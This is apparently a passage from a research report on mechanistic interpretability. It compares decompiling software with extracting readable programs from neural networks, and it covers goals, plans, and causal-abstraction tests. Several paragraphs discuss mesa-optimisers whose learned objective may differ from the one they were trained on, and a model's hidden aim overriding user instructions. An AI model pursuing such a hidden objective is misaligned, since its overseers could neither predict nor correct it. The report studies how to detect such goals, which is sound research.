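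| Software | Neural network | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Program binary | Weights | Well: both determine what the system computes |
| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture | Well: engineers know the rules of both exactly |
| Memory | Activations | Fairly well, but activations vary continuously |
| Variable in memory | Neuron or feature direction | Well only where features don't overlap |
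| Compiler | Training | Poorly: training has no fixed translation rules |
| Source code | None, except in compiled networks such as Tracr's | Poorly |
| Named library functions | None | Poorly |

His main argument concerns the number of possible inputs. Two 32-bit numbers can form about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> pairs, far too many to examine one by one, but the expression `x + y` describes what happens to every pair. Programmers can understand a program over a vast range of inputs because its code is a short description of what it does with them. A network's weights are also a finite description, so in principle people could use them to understand the network in the same way.

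A reader can use such a description only if they know what the variables stand for. Olah points out that `y = x + 5` is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what *x* and *y* are. Reverse engineers usually have no variable names, and they may first have to work out which stretches of memory form one variable. Olah concludes that finding the equivalent of variables in a network is arguably the central task of mechanistic interpretability.

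In some ways, neural networks are easier to decompile than software. A researcher who has the weights and architecture doesn't need to disassemble anything. Control flow is also simple, because a transformer runs the same layers in the same order on every input. But the reader still has to find the network's decisions in differences in what information attention moves and what values the MLPs produce, rather than in jumps to different instructions.

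### Where the comparison breaks down

Ordinary software normally begins as source code, so an analyst knows that a readable version once existed. The analyst can't assume this of a trained network, because its behaviour may come from many partial rules, as seems to happen with arithmetic in language models. In that case, there would be no compact program to recover.

Training also differs from compilation. A compiler follows definite rules, so Katz's and Fu's systems could learn to reverse them and check the results by compiling again. Gradient descent has no rule that turns a particular line of RASP into particular weights. Two networks with the same algorithm can look quite different inside, as Huang's networks for finding the most frequent letter did. Tracr could compile an extracted program back into a network, but a difference between the new weights and the trained ones would not mean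 that the program was wrong. The researcher would have to compare what the two networks compute.

The continuous values cause another problem. A software decompiler can replace a shift by two places with a multiplication by 4, and the two are exactly equal as long as the result fits in the register. In a trained network, an attention matrix rarely matches a rule like "the same token" or "one position earlier" exactly. D-RASP accepts the rule if the network's answers stay nearly the same, and someone has to choose how much difference to allow. Small errors can add up over many replacements, and a weak effect that looks like noise on the test inputs might matter on others.

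Variables also overlap differently in neural networks than in software. Software often reuses storage. In the example, `rdi` holds *n* and later 4*n*, but the second value erases the first, so the decompiler can treat them as two variables. Programs sometimes pack several small values into one byte, but they also contain the instructions that separate them exactly. With superposition, the values overlap at the same time and can't always be separated exactly. Olah calls neurons with several meanings "a really tricky problem" for reverse engineering.

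Olah mentions a shortcut, similar to D-RASP's, for transformers without MLPs. Linearity lets researchers describe every operation in these models in terms of the model's inputs and outputs. He compares this to describing a function by its arguments and return value, without its intermediate variables, and adds that this shortcut isn't possible in most cases.

Another kind of neural-network decompiler is easy to confuse with these. Developers often compile a trained network into an executable file for a phone or another device, and security researchers have built tools that reverse this step. These tools recover the network's layers and weights, which lets users copy the network or run it elsewhere. They don't recover an algorithm from the weights, so someone who wants to know what the network is doing would still have all the interpretability work to do.

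### Is RASP really like assembly?

Thurnherr compared RASP to assembly code, not source code, and there is a good case for this. His decompiler writes one operation and up to three arguments per line, much like an assembly instruction. The operations correspond closely to the network's attention heads and MLPs, which play the role of hardware. The programs also have no meaningful variable names and no named subroutines to show which lines belong together.

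However, translating assembly into machine code mostly means looking up each instruction, while translating RASP into weights takes a compiler. Tracr reserves space for variables in a way that resembles how an ordinary compiler assigns them to registers. RASP is also more abstract than assembly. A single `select` compares every pair of positions, which would take two nested loops in assembly. Someone who has learned the notation can see how the seven-line D-RASP program copies a list, but would probably need longer to understand the 18 instructions in the example above.

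RASP seems closer to the intermediate representation in SK2Decompile, where the structure resembles source code but the names are placeholders, so Thurnherr's comparison treats it as slightly too low-level. But his conclusion about goals and plans doesn't depend on this. Even the original C function, with all its names, contains no hint of why anyone would want the list, so a goal could be missing from a RASP program no matter how high-level the language was.

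### How analysts work out what a program is for

Human analysts, such as those who study malware, often discover what a program is for. Much of their evidence comes from outside the algorithm. To open a file or send data, a program normally has to call functions supplied by the operating system or a library. Many programs find these functions by name when they start, so the names survive in a stripped file. This is usually how a decompiler recognises `malloc`. Tan and colleagues also use such names, keeping `memcpy`, a standard function for copying memory, in their intermediate representation when it appears in the decompiler's output. Messages and web addresses often survive as well, because the program needs the text itself.

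Suppose a program reads every file in a folder, saves an encrypted copy and deletes the original. It could be a privacy tool or ransomware, and the encryption code could be identical in both. A message demanding payment would show that it was ransomware. Knowing where the program sends the key, or that it arrived as an email attachment, would also help. An analyst who saw only the encryption code and the loop that applies it to each file would have little evidence of which kind of program it was.

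It is hard to say how much analysts depend on these clues, because none of the 53 metrics in Kohli's survey measures whether a reader can work out the purpose of recovered code. They cover whether the code compiles, how readable it is and how closely it resembles the original. Some indirect evidence comes from the systems in the survey, several of which give the language model the functions that the code calls or the program's read-only data, where text usually sits. Kohli and colleagues also found that stripping the names mainly made the recovered code less readable, while heavy optimisation reduced performance more generally. Malware authors often encrypt the text in their programs and disguise the library calls, which suggests they think the clues matter. When the clues are hidden in this way, analysts can run the program on an isolated machine and watch what it does.

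Weights contain no readable messages or calls to named functions. A part of a network that pursued some outcome would use the same kinds of matrix multiplication as a part that checked spelling. A language model also has only one kind of output, the scores for the next token. When software lets a model use tools, the model's text may contain a recognisable command to delete a file, but only once the model has written it. In ordinary software, an analyst can find the call to a delete function before the program runs.

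A network's only labels are its tokens. They work well in the D-RASP programs for copying a list or matching brackets, because those tasks are about tokens. They would help much less with a variable in a language model that is many steps away from any word. A reader would have to work out what that variable meant from what affects it and what it affects. Olah thinks the meaning of a variable in ordinary software also comes from how the program uses it, so the task isn't hopeless. But anyone looking for a goal in such a program would first need to know what pattern of use would count as one.

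## What would a goal or a plan look like in a program?

Two short programs that steer a robot in exactly the same way can differ in whether they contain anything like a goal. The robot moves on a grid of eight open squares around a wall, and its charger stands on square c:

```
a  b  c
d  #  f
g  h  i
```

At each turn, the robot moves up, right, down or left, or stays where it is. The first program searches for a route:

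```
target = c
routes = every route from here that avoids walls and repeats
         no square, shortest first
plan   = the first of these routes that ends at target
move   = the first step of plan (stay if already at target)
```

From h, the program lists the one-step routes to g and i, then the two-step routes to d and f, then the three-step routes to a and c. The last of these ends at the target, so the plan is i, f, c, and the robot moves right. When two routes are equally short, the program prefers the one that starts by going up. The second program is a table of moves:

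```
moves = { a: right,  b: right,  c: stay,   d: up,
          f: up,     g: up,     h: right,  i: up }
move  = moves[here]
```

Both programs take the robot to c by a shortest route from every square. A reader of the first program can find the target even if a decompiler has replaced all the names with placeholders, because the program tests every route against one constant. The table has no such constant, so a reader has to work out what the program does by following its eight arrows and noticing that they all lead to c. With a million squares, this would take a computer.

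The programs also respond differently to changes:

| Change | Search program | Table of moves |
|---|---|---|
| Someone moves the charger to g | Still goes to c | Still goes to c |
| Someone edits the stored target to g | Goes to g from every square | No target to edit, and all eight moves would have to change |
| Someone builds a wall on f and adds it to the program's map | Goes round the other way | No map to update, and from h or i the robot ends up pushing against the wall |

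Neither program responds when the charger moves, because neither detects it. The first program's goal is a square. If its first line were `target = find(charger)`, the robot would follow the charger around the grid. Nobody could tell this third program from the other two by watching the robot while the charger stays on c.

The search program's `plan` variable meets this report's working definition of a plan because it represents future moves and helps cause the present one. For example, when the wall on f blocks the second step of the route from h, the first step changes from right to left. In the table, by contrast, changing the entry for i would not affect the move at h.

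### Goals as parts of the mechanism

On one account, only a program that searches has a goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. When training produces a network that is an optimiser, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective may differ from the base objective, which is the one the training procedure optimised.

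Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on its internal structure, and behaviour alone can't settle it. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for ways to do so. The person who designed the cap did the searching. Similarly, an engineer might have made the table of moves by running the search program once from each square and saving the answers. The table would then be a product of optimisation, but not an optimiser.

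Under this definition, a reader of code can look for a set of candidates, a score, and a choice that depends on the score. If the code has all three, reading it can also settle questions that behaviour in training leaves open. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and its behaviour would be the same either way until it met a blue door. In a readable program, these would be two different scoring rules, like `target = c` and `target = find(charger)`.

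Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. A network without search could still push events in a consistent and dangerous direction, and a reader who looked only for search would miss this.

If a goal is a separate part, an engineer might be able to replace it. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) proposed doing this to a whole AI system. He assumed that the system has an internal concept of something people would want it to aim at, such as what its user intends, and a general-purpose search process that can work towards many different targets. Researchers would find both and make the concept the target of the search, which in the search program only requires changing `c` to `g`.

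Real search programs are seldom so easy to redirect, because they use shortcuts to avoid checking every possibility, as commenters on Wentworth's post objected. A faster program for the robot might store each square's distance from c, which is 0 for c, 1 for b and f, 2 for a and i, 3 for d and h, and 4 for g. It could then plan a route by always stepping to the unvisited neighbour with the lowest number. This works well for reaching c, but if someone changes the target to g without updating the numbers, the program plans a seven-move route round the ring from h to g, even though the two squares are adjacent.

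One commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program whose speed comes from highly specialised rules for judging who is likely to win. Those rules would be useless for a new aim, such as having as many pawns as possible. Another commenter similarly said that the shortcuts used in A*, a standard route-finding method, are specific to one setting and one goal. Wentworth answered that a program can generate such shortcuts automatically by temporarily ignoring some constraints. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance as an estimate for any target.

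The commenter who had mentioned A* also doubted that future systems would rely on search to this extent, because it uses so much computation. A system that can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations can't compare 10<sup>100</sup> plans. It might compare ten, and then most of the important work would be in proposing those ten. A goal read from the code can therefore be correct but incomplete. If the robot's program proposed only routes through b, the line `target = c` would still give the right destination, but it wouldn't show that every trip goes through b.

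The commenter eventually accepted that retargeting could work in a system that calls its search process repeatedly on smaller problems, if researchers retarget only the outermost call. The commenter still expected real systems to be tuned to the tasks in their training, with search in a minor role. Wentworth acknowledged that either of his assumptions could fail. He added that someone would still have to choose the right target, and that a slightly wrong one could be disastrous in a very capable system.

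### Goals as patterns in behaviour

On the rival account, the table has a goal too, at least while the grid stays the same. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, a person works through the electronics. From the design stance, the person follows the program and assumes it runs as designed. From the intentional stance, the person assumes the computer has certain goals and information, and works out the most rational move.

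Dennett defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, whether or not it "really" has them. He considers it a practical choice whether to view a system this way, and the same person can treat a chess computer as an opponent during a game and as a program when redesigning it. He thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from their design.

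Extracting a readable program from a network is an attempt to make the design stance usable again. But on Dennett's account, a system can have a goal even if a reader finds no stored target in its program. "It is trying to reach c" predicts every move of both robots on the original grid. With a wall on f, the same description correctly predicts that the search program will turn left at h, but wrongly predicts that the table will too. The description therefore holds in more circumstances for the search program than for the table, and someone could discover this without seeing any code.

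*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time, since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. An experimenter could put the cheese mostly on the left, or make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way. If the mouse has a chance to learn about the change and then chooses left, it is choosing because of the consequences. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe.

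The search program passes this test if it receives an up-to-date map, because a wall on f then changes its moves, but with a fixed map it fails, as the table does. A reader can therefore apply the definition to code by checking whether the choice of action depends on information about what actions lead to. A program could have this dependence without a list of candidates or a separate scoring rule.

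Kenton and colleagues count the process of training a network by reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the finished network, whose policy is frozen. Their test is whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. An ordinary thermostat isn't an agent because it wouldn't adapt if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, but the thermostat together with its designers is, since they would have built it differently. If they are right, decompiling the finished weights may fail to reveal a goal because the goal belongs to the training process. A trained network could still count as an agent if it could learn from its input how its surroundings work and adjust its actions accordingly.

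MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), asks how much better someone could predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. The goal is a utility function $U$, which gives every outcome a value. For each level of success at $U$, they take the most random policy that achieves that level, so that the model of the system assumes nothing beyond the goal and some degree of competence. For a single choice *d* among *k* options, made after observing *s*, the score is

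$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log q(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{k}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the system's actual policy and *q* ranges over those most-random policies. For a series of choices, the terms add up.

For example, if a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model does too, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual choice is −0.50. A random guess between left and right gets −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. So does a mouse that always avoids the cheese, because its choices are just as predictable.

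MEG gives the two robot programs identical scores on the original grid because it depends only on what they do there. It also depends on which outcomes the researcher thinks of measuring. Any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would have little point. The score may also be misleadingly low if the researcher overlooks the outcome a system is steering towards.

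Behaviour can also suggest a goal that is too narrow. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged an agent's target region on a grid from one square to as many as four. As the task became easier, the agent's score for its true reward fell. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares, so it looked as if it valued only those. A program that stored the whole region could have shown the wider goal.

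MacDermott and colleagues consider behavioural methods more practical for now, but they see possible advantages in looking inside a network. If researchers could reverse engineer its algorithms, they might be able to infer which variables the network is directed at, in a way that still holds in new situations.

The two accounts conflict most clearly over a very large table. A table with an entry for every combination of map, position and target on the nine squares would have at most about 41,000 entries. It would adapt to every change that the search program adapts to, so it would be an agent by Kenton's test, but it would not meet Hubinger's definition because it contains no search. This conflict has limited practical importance, because such tables quickly become impossible to store as the grid grows. A ten-by-ten grid has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible maps. A program of reasonable size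 that copes with most of them must compute its moves by some shorter procedure, and a reader might find a target in that procedure even if it isn't a search.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program in a general-purpose language, whether the program has it. This might seem to rule out finding goals in code.

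If a checker could tell whether any given program would ever bring the robot to c, it could also tell whether any given program finishes. For any program *P*, we could write a new program that first runs *P* and then drives the robot to c. The new program would reach c only if *P* finished. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it finishes.

The theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but it's still possible to analyse particular programs, and the eight-entry table is easy to check. The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", as many bug-finding tools do.

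The theorem also doesn't apply to RASP programs with a limited input length and a finite alphabet. These programs always finish and have a finite number of possible inputs, so someone could in principle settle any question about their behaviour by running them on every input. The obstacle is the number of inputs, which is about 10<sup>4,699</sup> for a language model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. If a program is short, it may be possible to write a proof that covers all its inputs at once.

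Hubinger and colleagues' definition falls partly outside the theorem because it concerns a program's structure. The two robot programs compute the same function on the original grid, so a reader can't tell them apart by that function but can see in the code which one stores a target. However, a line like `target = c` might never run, or its result might never affect a move, and in a general-purpose language no procedure can always detect this. For a particular program, a researcher can edit the target and see whether the robot goes somewhere else.

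### Where a plan can be

The robot's search program keeps lengthening its routes until one reaches the target. RASP has no loop of this kind, so a programmer would have to write out a fixed number of search rounds one after another.

A program can do this on the grid by working outwards from the target, c. Each square has its own position in the input, and c starts with a mark. In each round, a `select` matches every square with its neighbours, an `aggregate` averages their marks, and an elementwise operation marks any square whose average is above zero. The first round marks b and f, the second a and i, and the third d and h. The robot then moves to whichever neighbour was marked first. Three rounds are enough for every square on this grid, and with the same rule for ties, the moves match the table.

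A corridor of 100 squares would need nearly 100 rounds with this method, and each round takes at least one layer. Faster methods exist for some problems. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier proof that transformers can simulate certain step-by-step machines in a single pass with only a logarithmic number of layers. The number of layers therefore limits how far ahead a network can search in one pass, but the limit is not fixed at one step per layer.

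The unrolled program still has an editable target, but it no longer has a `plan` variable. It stores each square's distance from c and does not list the moves the robot will make. A reader could work out the route from the distances, but by this report's definition the program has a goal and arguably no plan. A network could plausibly use the same approach, so researchers who looked only for a stored sequence of future actions might miss how it reaches its target.

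Longer plans can develop over many passes, because a language model can write down a list of steps and follow it later. Attention also lets it use the internal vectors at earlier positions. In a standard language model, those vectors depend only on the weights and the earlier text, so anyone with the weights can recompute them from the text. Systems built around language models can also save notes to a file or call other software, such as a route planner. A program extracted from a single pass might therefore contain only an instruction to read the next item on a list stored in the text or a file.

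The same applies to goals. When a user tells a model what to do, the code might contain a line like `target = read(instruction)`. MacDermott and colleagues similarly point out that, for agents that receive instructions, a measurement must include the instruction to capture their goal-directedness fully. The code could show that the model follows instructions, and perhaps that some other aim overrides them in certain cases, but it couldn't show which goal the model will have in the future, because that depends on the instruction it receives.

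### A search compiled into weights

Pan and colleagues built a transformer that actually searches for a solution over many passes. It solves a version of the Boolean satisfiability problem, or SAT. The task is to decide whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that every clause, such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", is true. Twenty variables have about a million combinations of values, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every large formula.

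The solver is written in a small subset of Python with no loops and no branches that depend on the data. Like RASP, the language computes a variable for every position in the input. The paper's compiler, PARAT, turned the code into the weights of a transformer with seven layers and five attention heads per layer.

In each pass, the network reads the formula and the assignments it has written so far. It represents a clause as a vector with a 1 for each of the clause's three parts, and the assignments as a vector with a 1 for everything they haven't made false. Multiplying matching entries and adding the results counts how many parts of the clause could still be true. A count of 0 means the clause has failed. If the count is 1 and the variable in the remaining part has no value yet, that part has to be true. Attention lets the network do this for all clauses at once.

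Suppose a formula has two clauses, "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$" and "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or not $x_3$", and the network has guessed that $x_1$ is false and $x_2$ is true. The first clause can now be satisfied only if $x_3$ is true, so the network may write that $x_3$ is true. On the next pass, the second clause has a count of 0, so the network writes a token that means "backtrack". It then tries making $x_2$ false, which satisfies both clauses, and writes "SAT".

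The compiled network solved every formula correctly in 51 test sets of 2,000 formulas, with 4 to 20 variables. The method could need up to $p \cdot 2^{p+1}$ tokens for *p* variables, or about 42 million for 20 variables. In the tests, it never needed more than $8p \cdot 2^{0.08p}$, or about 485 for 20 variables, because each guess usually let the network deduce several other values.

This proves that a loop-free language can express every step of a search with backtracking. But the code for a single pass doesn't look much like a search. It examines one partial assignment and applies a list of rules in order, such as writing "SAT" if every clause is true, or backtracking if a clause has failed and there is still a guess to undo. It never compares alternative assignments. The search appears only when the network runs repeatedly on its own output text, which records what it has tried. To apply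 Hubinger's definition, a reader would have to count the network, the text and the repeated runs as one system. The goal is easier to find, because the code for every pass tests whether all the clauses are true.

Running a model repeatedly also makes Rice's theorem relevant again, at least in principle. Pan and colleagues cite earlier proofs that transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer, if they can generate as much text as they need. No procedure could then answer every question about how such systems behave, even though each pass is a bounded program. Real models can read only a limited amount of text, so this result describes an ideal case.

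Writing a search into a network's weights doesn't show that training would produce the same search. Pan and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers on written examples of the method. These networks gave the right answer more than 99% of the time when the number of variables was within the training range, even on formulas generated in a different way. With more variables, their accuracy fell sharply. The compiled network's builders also limited it to 20 variables, but a reader could find that limit in its code.

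## When is a program true of a network and not just a match for its behaviour?

A program can do a network's job without describing how the network does it. The clearest examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The trained network is a policy, a rule that chooses an action based on what the system has observed. Some researchers replace it with a programmatic policy, a short readable program that they often find by imitating the network's behaviour without examining its internals.

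### A program that drives in the network's place

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to drive a simulated racing car and then searched for a program that acted like it. They limited the search to programs that use `if` statements to choose between PID controllers, which are standard engineering devices that push a measured quantity towards a target. The search repeatedly made small changes to a program and kept the version whose actions were closest to the network's on a set of recorded situations.

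A slightly wrong program soon gets into situations that the network never meets, such as heading for a wall. The researchers therefore let each new program drive a lap, computed what the network would have done at every moment, and added the results to the set. When they left out this step, the search found no program that could finish a race within twelve hours. In tidier notation, the program for the accelerator is:

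```
if the car is within 0.001 of the middle of the track:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40
error      = target - rpm
accelerate = 3.97 * error
           + 0.01 * (sum of the last five errors)
           + 48.79 * (previous rpm - current rpm)
```

The program used only two of the 29 sensors, engine speed (`rpm`) and position on the track. It was slower than the network on both training tracks, with lap times of 62 seconds against 54 on one and 159 against 110 on the other. But it finished races on four new tracks where the network crashed every time. It was also simple enough for standard software to prove, for example, that the accelerator setting can't jump by 0.49 or more if the engine speed has barely changed over the last six readings. The network was too large for the verification tools of the time.

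These are good reasons to use the program, but they are not evidence about the network. The two don't even behave alike, since the program finishes races that the network can't. Verma and colleagues describe their work as replacing the network with readable code, and the differences are welcome for that purpose.

This program could easily mislead anyone looking for goals. It contains an explicit target, an engine speed of 0.44 or 0.40, but the search template gave every controller a target, so the program would have had one whatever was inside the network. Training rewarded the network based on the car's speed, angle and position, not engine speed.

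*Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) still uses imitation, and reports simple programs that swing up a pendulum almost as well as the networks they imitate. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (Orfanos and Lelis, 2023) instead translates the policy network itself into a program. A ReLU unit treats positive and negative inputs differently, so it works like an `if` statement, and everything between the units is a weighted sum. The program's branches therefore correspond to real states of the network. But 20 units can be on or off in about a million combinations, so the translation is likely to be readable only for very small networks.

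*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) has a language model explain a readable scheduling policy in plain English. The paper suggests checking that the explanation mentions only concepts in the program and gets the sign of each coefficient right. These checks would show that the explanation is true of the program, but showing that a program is true of a network takes a different kind of test.

### Swapping values between runs

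Match accuracy, the main score for D-RASP programs, compares only the final answers. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of the intermediate steps. The test starts with a program that might explain the network and a map that links each of the program's variables to a part of the network. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if changing one of those parts always has the same effect as changing the matching variable in the program.

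The changes are interchange interventions. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records the state of the chosen part. They then run the network on another input, the base, but replace that part's state with the recorded one. They make the same swap in the program, and its output should match the network's.

Geiger and colleagues' example is a network that adds three numbers. Their hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then the third:

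```
s      = x + y
w      = z
output = s + w
```

Suppose the researcher thinks a location L in the network holds *s*. On the base input 1, 2, 3, the program computes *s* = 3 and *w* = 3 and outputs 6. On the source input 4, 5, 6, it computes *s* = 9 and *w* = 6 and outputs 15. If *s* comes from the source and everything else from the base, the program outputs 9 + 3 = 12. If the researcher is right, the network should also output 12 when it runs on 1, 2, 3 with the state of L taken from its run on 4, 5, 6.

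Swapping can expose a network that gets every sum right by other means. Suppose two internal units each carry half of the total, and the last layer adds them. On 1, 2, 3 the units hold 3 and 3, and on 4, 5, 6 they hold 7.5 and 7.5. Replacing one unit's 3 with 7.5 gives 7.5 + 3 = 10.5, whereas the corresponding swap in the program above gives 12. The program is therefore not true of this network, even though their answers match on every input.

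A single successful swap proves little, though. With these particular numbers, a network that adds a different pair first would also output 12. A less regular source input separates the possibilities:

| What L really holds | Output with source 4, 5, 6 | Output with source 5, 0, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 12 | 8 |
| *y* + *z* | 12 | 10 |
| *x* + *z* | 12 | 16 |
| *x* + *y* + *z* | 15 | 14 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

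The full definition therefore covers every pair of inputs. Write $C$ for the program, $N$ for the network, $a$ for the base and $a'$ for the source. The condition is

$$C^{\,s \leftarrow a'}(a) = N^{\,L \leftarrow a'}(a) \quad \text{for all } a, a',$$

where the superscripts mean that *s* or L takes its value from the run on $a'$. With the digits 0 to 9 there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs. The location for *w* has to pass the same test.

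An older method is to train a probe, a small separate model, to read a quantity from a network's internal state. However, a probe can find a quantity that the network never uses. Geiger and colleagues studied BERT on a task that required it to compare two noun phrases. Probes found the relation between the phrases at nearly all the locations tested, but swaps showed that only a few of those locations affected the answer in the right way.

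Even there, the program was only partly true of BERT. The researchers tested a million pairs drawn from 1,000 examples and looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap worked. For most variables, this group included a sizeable part of the 1,000 examples, but not all of them. Researchers now usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents it as a measure of how close a program is to being an abstraction of a network.

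That work also covers variables spread over many neurons, as we would expect from superposition. The researcher uses a reversible map to convert the network's state into new coordinates, swaps some of them, and converts the result back. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes how to use swaps in training as well, so that a network comes to have the internal structure of a chosen program.

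A researcher could test the racing program in the same way. Suppose a location in the driving network held the target engine speed. The researcher would copy its state from a moment when the car was off-centre into a moment when the car was in the middle of the track. The target would fall from 0.44 to 0.40, so the accelerator setting should fall by 3.97 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 5 × 0.04, or about 0.16. If no location in the network behaved like this, the target would be a feature of the program alone.

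### Stacking one description on another

Causal abstraction gives an exact meaning to Thurnherr's idea of building further abstractions on top of RASP. One map takes the network's states to the variables of a RASP program, a second takes those variables to the fewer variables of a shorter algorithm, and a third takes the algorithm to a statement such as "it keeps the engine at a target speed". Together, the maps give a single map from the network to the statement. If every level passes all its swaps, the combined map does too, because changing the target speed in the statement corresponds to a specific change at each level below, and every level predicts the same result.

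The racing program has the upper part of such a stack. A reader can recognise a PID controller from the program's variables and then state what the controller maintains. The lowest map, from the network to the program, is missing, so that statement is true of the program but may be false of the network.

In practice, each level is only approximately right, and the errors add up. If the RASP program mispredicts 5% of the network's swaps, the algorithm 5% of the program's and the statement 5% of the algorithm's, then up to 15% of the statement's predictions about the network could be wrong. With ten levels, which is not many for Daniel Filan's nested pseudocode, up to 50% could be wrong. Similarly, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, by Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva, proves an upper limit on how far two networks' interpretations can differ. The limit is a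 sum that includes separate terms for errors in describing each network.

Because the maps combine, a researcher can make the swap for the top-level statement directly in the network and measure how often it works, instead of relying on the sum. But an accuracy of 85% doesn't show which cases fail. A goal might make a difference in only a few situations, and all of them could be among the 15% that fail.

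### Several programs can pass the same test

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether these tests single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two bits. The network was small enough for them to enumerate its possible explanations. XOR itself has many programs, including these two:

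```
(x or y) and not (x and y)
(x and not y) or (y and not x)
```

The researchers tested only two candidates when they started from programs. Both passed every swap, and between them they fitted the network in 159 ways. Starting from the network instead, the researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. The neurons of each circuit could be labelled with logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways, which gives about 45,500 explanations, most of them incompatible with each other.

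As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

But XOR is an unusually weak test. Two bits have only four combinations, so apart from small amounts of noise there are only 16 pairs of inputs to swap between. The table for the three-number example shows that a few badly chosen pairs can make different programs look the same, while another pair can separate them. A program for copying lists has to pass far more swap tests than one for XOR. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toys, but they think anyone who believes the problem disappears in large models should show why. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, they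 found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

One pragmatic reply is that several explanations can be acceptable if each one predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. This is reasonable for XOR, where all the explanations give the same output for every possible input. It is less satisfactory for goals, because someone who wants to replace a network's goal needs to know where it is, and two explanations that put it in different places lead to different edits.

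### A map can do the program's work

If the map from the network to the program is too flexible, the wrong program can fit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, then under certain assumptions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that every output can be reached from every layer. The network also needs enough neurons to hold the algorithm's variables.

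Roughly, this works because each internal state then identifies the whole input. A complicated enough map can act as a lookup table that assigns each state whatever values the algorithm's variables should have. After a swap, the map can select a state that happens to produce the required output. The map then contains all the steps of the algorithm, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinguishable.

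The researchers showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. With a neural network as the map, the algorithm passed 100% of its swaps in untrained language models with random weights. The largest model they tested began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but with the most complex map, the algorithm passed nearly all its swaps from the start.

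The obvious remedy is to restrict the map. With linear maps, the algorithm scored close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and its scores during training roughly followed the model's ability. But a linear map can miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly, and there is evidence that some networks do this. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. They say their results make linear maps look right, but they can't justify that intuition formally.

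Testing on new cases also helps. The nonlinear map did badly when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. This suggests that it had memorised facts about particular names instead of finding a variable that the model uses.

D-RASP is less exposed to this problem because it uses no trained map. Its variables come from multiplying out the network's own weight matrices, so there is no extra model that could contain the algorithm. The later steps, pruning and replacing matrices, do involve fitting, but they mostly remove things. Replacing attention heads in real language models also needed no trained map, since the programs' patterns were inserted directly into the running model.

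### Descriptions that hold only on familiar inputs

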